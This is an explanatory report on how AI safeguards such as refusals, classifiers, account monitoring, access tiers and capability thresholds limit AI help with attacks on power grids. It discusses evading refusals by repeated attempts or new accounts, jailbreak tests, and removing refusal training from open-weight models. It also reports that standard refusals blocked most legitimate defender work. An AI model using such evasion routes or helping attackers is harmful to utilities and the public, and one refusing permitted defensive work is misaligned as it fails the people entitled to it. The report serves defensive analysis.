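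A harmful project can also consist almost entirely of acceptable requests. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread over several sessions, accounts and products, into a harmful project. It therefore assesses cyber risk by the operation or campaign. The problem is greater for planning than for execution, because a request to write an attack program is fairly easy to recognise, while planning a grid attack mostly involves ordinary questions about engineering, staffing, budgets and repair times.

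Models are getting better at recognising harm that only the context reveals. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handles such cases more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests covered conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message revealed the user's intent. But a careful attacker planning to disrupt a power grid might not reveal their intent even over a whole conversation, because their questions can sound like a utility consultant's.

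Stricter refusals would mostly affect people who mean no harm. Suppose 100,000 people a year ask a model how operators restore a grid, and ten of them are planning an attack. A filter that stops 90% of the attackers and only 1% of everyone else would stop nine attackers and about 1,000 other people. Those nine could still learn how grids are restored from a textbook.

OpenAI has measured how much refusals hinder defenders in some cybersecurity tasks. When a defender needed a working demonstration that a flaw was exploitable, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% of tasks with standard safeguards and 90% with the reduced refusals that OpenAI offers to vetted defenders. For authorised simulations of attacks, completion rose from 8% to 66%. The model was the same in both conditions, so the standard safeguards were preventing most of this work. Some of it would also be useful to attackers, which is why OpenAI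 restricts it.

A model can become safer with only a small increase in wrongful refusals. On OpenAI's biology tests, Astra handled 97.0% of dual-use requests safely, up from 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while wrongful refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.1% to 2.2%. In a wider set of safety tests, Astra became both safer and less likely to refuse harmless requests. Better training can therefore sometimes improve both, but it can't help a model tell a malicious user from a legitimate one when they send the same words.

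### Refusal rate and uplift

A refusal rate is the share of requests in a particular test that a model declines. Uplift also depends on how the model answers requests that the test's designers didn't anticipate.

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without a model. They ask a model 200 questions and it refuses 180 of them. One of the 20 answers corrects a misunderstanding that would have ruined the plan, and the chance of success rises to 3%. The model refused 90% of the questions and still tripled the attacker's chances. If another model answers all 200 questions but provides only what the attacker already knew from public sources, the chance of success stays at 1%.

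Refusal rates also depend heavily on who wrote the test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%, so the share that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. This is a real improvement if the tests are representative, but OpenAI says a similar set contains prompts made to defeat earlier models, so an older model would be expected to do badly. An attacker who gets through 8.5% of the time might also get all of the help they need, or none of it.

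Another error is to mistake refusals for inability. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed for dangerous biological work. Astra scored 63.3%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%.

These percentages correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, so 16 of the 60 responses were refusals or incomplete. If Astra had been as accurate on those 16 as on the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the experts' score.

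The planning trial proposed earlier would measure the effect of safeguards directly. If the groups with and without safeguards wrote equally good plans, the safeguards would have done little to hinder planning, whatever the refusal rate.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker can ask again after a refusal. If a model refuses each attempt with probability r, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one answer in n attempts is:

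1 − rⁿ

Refusals are a weak safeguard against an attacker who keeps trying. If a model refuses each request with probability r = 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that it complies at least once in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

With a 90% refusal rate, closing the account after three refusals lowers the attacker's chance of getting an answer to 27% (1 − 0.9³), because at least one of the first three attempts must succeed.

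The rule protects even better when the attacker needs several answers. If the provider never closes the account, the chance of getting at least five answers in 20 attempts is 4.3%. If the provider closes it at the third refusal, the chance of getting five answers before then is about 0.018%, or 1 in 5,700. Closing the account thus cuts the chance of getting five answers by a factor of more than 200, compared with a factor of more than 3 for one answer. OpenAI is similarly less worried about a single response on biological weapons that slips through, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps.

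All these figures assume that attempts are independent, which is rarely accurate. Suppose one model always refuses nine topics out of ten and always answers the tenth, while another refuses each request independently with 90% probability. Both have a 90% refusal rate, but asking about one randomly chosen topic 20 times gives a 10% chance of at least one answer from the first model and an 88% chance from the second. Assuming independence can also understate an attacker's chances, because the attacker may learn from each refusal and do better on the next attempt.

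Testers can avoid the assumption by measuring repeated attempts directly. In one of OpenAI's tests, an automated attacker adjusts its approach over a conversation, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a fixed number of attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than earlier models. The test is more useful than a single-attempt refusal rate because it is closer to what a persistent person does.

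New accounts weaken the three-refusal rule. Someone who could open seven accounts would have 21 attempts, and their chance of getting at least one answer would return to 89%. Closure therefore works best if accounts are costly to open or the provider can recognise returning users. If the provider had a 50% chance of recognising the attacker at each new account and then banned them permanently, their overall chance of getting an answer would not exceed about 43%, however many accounts they tried to open. OpenAI's threat model includes activity spread over several accounts and the theft of trusted users' accounts.

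A rule that closes an account after three refusals would also cut off some ordinary customers. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 2% of a grid engineer's legitimate questions, close to the rate in OpenAI's biology tests. An engineer who asked 100 questions would have a 32% chance of losing the account. Providers therefore have good reason to review suspicious accounts before closing them, even though the delay gives attackers more time.

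### Models outside a provider's control

A provider can close accounts on its own service, but once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor requests, ban users, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* adds that anyone with the model's parameters can often easily reverse its refusal training.

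In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the most capable closed models on cyber tasks. It had measured a gap of six to ten months in 2025. On 70 tests of individual cyber skills, GLM-5.2 matched the best models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier.

The comparison was less favourable on longer operations. On the 32-step corporate network described earlier, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months before it and wasn't at the frontier even then. DeepSeek's gap on long operations was therefore probably wider than the headline estimate. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and can't tell whether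 a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

Refusals hardly interfered with AISI's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, but a few repeat attempts got past the refusal, much as in the independent case above. The open-weight models were also cheap. AISI estimated that a long run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models it also tested.

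AISI warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump that closed models had made in April 2026. Later evidence suggests this caution was justified. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, and found that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. Kimi K3 helped with offensive cyber tasks without resistance, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Frenos found a similarly large gap in industrial attack planning between the best commercial models and the open-weight ones.

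Open-weight models limit how much a provider's safeguards can achieve. Suppose an attacker succeeds 0.1% of the time without AI, 0.3% with the best open-weight model and 1% with the best closed model. If the closed model's safeguards were perfect, the attacker would switch to the open-weight model, and their chance of success would fall from 1% to 0.3%. That is a large reduction, but the closed model's refusals could not lower it to the 0.1% rate without AI.

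The delay is useful because defenders can use the strongest models before attackers have equivalents without safeguards. But a few months may not be enough for a power company. Updating software on equipment in substations and power plants often requires a planned outage, help from the manufacturer and a regulator's approval. According to the trade magazine POWER, flaws in this sector take months or years to repair after they are discovered.

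### What refusals are still good for

Developers still have reason to keep refusals, which stop people who are curious, angry or lazy and won't try again. Such people probably greatly outnumber those willing to spend months on an attack, though nobody has measured how often one refusal is enough to make someone give up on sabotage.

Refusals also slow determined users down, as they did in RAND's hacking trial. A group with no engineers may not be able to tell whether a vague or incomplete answer is missing something important, so even a partial refusal could lead it to a worse plan.

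Repeated refusals can also help a provider identify users who deserve a closer look, even if no single request proves bad intent. But legitimate security specialists trigger repeated refusals too. A defender who wanted GPT-5.6 Sol to demonstrate flaws would have failed about 95% of the time under standard safeguards and would soon have looked like a persistent attacker. Repeated refusals are therefore much more informative if the provider already knows which users are defenders.

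### Classifiers and account monitoring

A classifier is a separate program that sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless. OpenAI runs a quick classifier over every conversation with Astra to find sensitive topics, then sends flagged conversations to a slower model that can block a response. In higher-risk settings, another kind of classifier monitors the model's internal activity while it writes and pauses the output for a check if a harmful answer seems likely. These checks can stop an answer even when the model doesn't refuse.

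A second safeguard helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a model fails to refuse 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10% of harmful answers. If these errors are independent, only 1% of requests get past both, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds falls from 88% to 18%. If the classifier instead misses half of the harmful answers the model gives, 5% of requests get through and the chance is 64%. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from the classifiers for this reason.

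Published evidence suggests that layered safeguards make misuse harder but not impossible. In one measured part of OpenAI's tests, its automated attackers used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on powerful chips, with access to internal information that an outsider wouldn't have. Previously known jailbreaks no longer produced working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but the search found new ones that got the model to help with exploits. OpenAI then added protections against them. Outsiders can't tell how long a real attacker would need, because OpenAI withholds many details to avoid helping attackers.

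These results concern exploits, which a tester can run to see whether they work. A classifier would have much more trouble screening a plan. The Frontier Model Forum notes that screening for malicious intent in cybersecurity often requires context, such as who the user is and what they are targeting, and an answer about restoring a grid includes neither.

Account monitoring provides some of this context. A provider can look at a user's behaviour over weeks and notice, for example, that the questions are becoming more specific. OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts that it considers higher risk and gives its monitoring more context for those users. This is a sensible way to spare other users the stricter refusals, although a patient attacker might never look unusual enough to be considered higher risk.

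Monitoring catches attackers (Anthropic has banned 832 accounts), but often only after they have received some help. In the Mexican case, OpenAI banned the accounts involved, though it hasn't said how soon. Manual review is slow, and closer surveillance intrudes on the privacy of innocent users. An attacker who splits the work between two companies' models may also look harmless to both.

### The thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards

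Developers apply the strictest safeguards only to models that cross certain thresholds. According to the Frontier Model Forum's comparison, accurate as of January 2026, the cyber thresholds mostly concern a model's ability to give substantial help to people with little expertise or to carry out whole attacks without human intervention.

The companies' thresholds differ in their details. Amazon's is met if a model would materially help a moderately skilled person find and exploit valuable new flaws, beyond what other public research or tools would provide. One of Meta's thresholds is the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if, without a person guiding it, it can develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from only a general goal.

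OpenAI concluded in September 2026 that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level. The company had already delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. The threshold affected what OpenAI did, which is better evidence than a written promise. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were sufficient.

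The main weakness of these thresholds for power grids is that they measure hacking. A model could become excellent at electrical engineering, estimating repair times and organising large teams without being able to find a software flaw. It might then help considerably with planning an attack without reaching any threshold. OpenAI partly addresses this by including disruption of industrial control systems among its catastrophic scenarios, and Microsoft's high threshold mentions attacks on critical infrastructure, but neither company gives a test for planning. Until developers can measure help with planning, it matters little whether the threshold is $10 billion or $100 billion of damage.

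### Restricting access to the strongest functions

When OpenAI released Astra, it initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Access restrictions can depend on who is asking, which refusals usually can't do. OpenAI's Daybreak programme restricts access in tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on certain models for verified defensive work, while Daybreak Red covers more sensitive work, such as authorised attack simulations, and requires separate approval.

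Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. According to OpenAI, they must verify their identity and protect the account with a physical security key. Approved users must also switch Daybreak on for the work in question. These checks would make it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, which addresses one weakness of the three-refusal rule.

The rules for Astra have become tighter than OpenAI's first results might suggest. In the system card, Astra's completion rate for demonstrating flaws rose from 2.4% to 92% with Daybreak Blue. But by November 2026, Blue customers were getting Astra with its standard safeguards, and only Red customers had reduced refusals. OpenAI was working on extending the reduced refusals to Blue, but until then most vetted defenders couldn't get the performance that the 92% figure describes.

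Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported another drawback of the safeguards. OpenAI warned that they might slow or stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including long-running ones unrelated to cybersecurity.

Anthropic was more restrictive with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it announced Project Glasswing, a coalition of 12 large technology companies that would use the unreleased model to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. POWER reports that the model had already found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system widely used in firewalls and critical infrastructure, for 27 years.

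Both programmes give defenders a head start and keep the strongest functions away from most attackers, at least for a while. Neither company has published evidence of how many attackers its programme has kept out, a number that would be hard to measure. The Frontier Model Forum warns that people can fabricate credentials or change employers, and that some insiders are a threat. Vetting can also exclude small organisations that lack the staff to go through it.

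This could be a problem in the United States, which has 3,300 utilities. A large utility can employ people to apply for access and act on the findings, but a small rural one may have no security team. After the attacks on American water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, along with Daybreak access and technical assistance, according to its *Daybreak for frontline defenders*. Some teams used this help to check system configurations and develop repairs while the water systems kept running.

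Restricted access has the same gap as the thresholds. Daybreak and Glasswing limit who can use advanced hacking abilities, but anyone can still ask a general-purpose model how grids work. Closing that gap would require utilities, universities and their suppliers to verify themselves before asking about electrical engineering. That would be a great burden for little benefit, since textbooks would remain open to everyone.

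### Protecting the grid itself

Grid companies can reduce the damage from an attack regardless of which model, if any, the attacker used. The most direct measure against hackers is to separate the networks that run equipment from the office network and the internet. After the Mexican intrusion, Dragos recommended secure remote access and strong authentication, which are fairly ordinary precautions.

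Separation is rarely complete, because engineers need to reach distant sites and companies want data from them. The practical aim is few, well-guarded connections. POWER also advises utilities to combine their security monitoring. It cites research showing that in 75% of breaches, existing records should have revealed the intrusion, but the warning signs were scattered across several systems and nobody acted on them. The figure comes from Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products, but fragmented monitoring is a plausible problem for companies that monitor IT and OT separately.

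Manual operation limits what an intruder can achieve after getting in, as it did in Ukraine in 2015. It requires enough trained people and equipment that still works by hand, and a utility shouldn't count on it without rehearsing it.

The hypothetical four-stage attack shows how these measures could offset a model's help. With help at three stages, the attacker's chance of success was 0.00675. Suppose better separation reduces the chance of access from 0.05 to 0.01, and manual operation reduces the chance of causing and sustaining the effect from 0.3 to 0.1:

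0.9 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.00045

That is close to the attacker's 0.0003 chance without a model and before the improvements. The numbers are invented, and no published study has measured how much either precaution reduces an AI-assisted attacker's chances. But unlike a refusal, both precautions would work just as well against an attacker using an open-weight model.

Spare equipment shortens outages. This matters most for the very large attacks described earlier, which require the power to stay off for days. If spare transformers let utilities restore supply to 10 million people in three days instead of a week, the cost would fall from about $10 billion to $4.3 billion at the earlier daily rate. Spares also help after storms and physical sabotage, when network separation is no use. However, they are expensive, and a transformer that suits one substation may not fit another.

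Improvements of this kind take years. The US Department of Energy's Project Armor is a five-year programme to assess and upgrade the cyber and physical security of critical energy sites, according to MeriTalk. The plan dates from April 2026, and no results are available yet. Even if it goes well, several generations of open-weight models will probably appear before it ends. Utilities can do some of the work sooner and more cheaply, starting with a complete list of the software they run and giving priority to the systems that connect their office and industrial networks.
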